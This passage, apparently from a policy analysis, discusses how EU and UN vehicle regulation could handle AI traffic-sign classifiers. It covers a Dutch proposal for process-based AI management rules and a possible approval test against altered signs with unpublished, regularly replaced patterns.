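In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a different way to regulate AI in vehicles. Manufacturers would have an AI management system alongside the systems they already need for safety, cyber security and software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, it would cover data handling, model development, verification and validation, change control, and monitoring in use. The proposal would regulate these processes rather than set technical requirements, which would avoid both product-specific AI tests and a new approval for each model update.

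There is a good case for this, because a test written for today's classifiers may make no sense for an end-to-end network, while rules on training data and change control apply to both. A fixed set of test signs would also quickly lose its value because developers would train on it. Monthly retraining for five vehicle types could also give authorities 60 notifications a year to examine.

Process rules can also cover development work that no test on a finished car reveals. For example, an auditor who checks where the training images came from may find a supply-chain weakness that thousands of successful track runs would not expose.

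R155 already relies on a management system, and adding another would not establish how much resistance to altered signs is enough. In the German trial audit, the sign classifier passed a review of its training and test images but did badly under attack.

Dropping re-approval for model updates is the riskiest part of the proposal, because retraining can remove the resistance to attacks that the approved network showed. The management system could require new attack tests before each release, but unless the authority has agreed a pass mark, the manufacturer alone would decide whether the results are good enough.

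### Where a criterion could come from

None of these rules currently supplies the missing performance criterion. ISA sets numerical requirements but excludes vandalised signs. Article 15 mentions the attack but sets no numerical requirement and does not apply directly. R185 uses a human driver as the benchmark for the car but does not specify how to measure the difference. ISO/PAS 8800 and the UN reference document can improve the evidence manufacturers submit, but neither sets criteria for when an authority should refuse approval.

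The ISA regulation would be the easiest to adapt because it already has a procedure in which the technical service chooses signs, puts them up and checks the result against a pass mark. The Commission could add a test of how the car responds to altered signs that a competent driver still reads correctly. The car might pass if, in a stated number of runs, it never accelerates above the true limit because of the sign.

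Such a test would examine the car's behaviour, whatever kind of network it uses, so it would fit alongside the process rules that the Netherlands wants. It would suit car B better than car A, which never controls its own speed and would need a separate criterion for what it displays. The test would not cover a hidden sign at roadworks, so the Commission would need a second criterion for that.

Someone would then have to keep the altered signs up to date. Amending an EU regulation takes far longer than designing a new sticker, so the regulation could set only the pass mark, and technical services could choose unpublished patterns and replace them regularly. Different services would use patterns of different strength, so they would have to compare their results on the same car from time to time.
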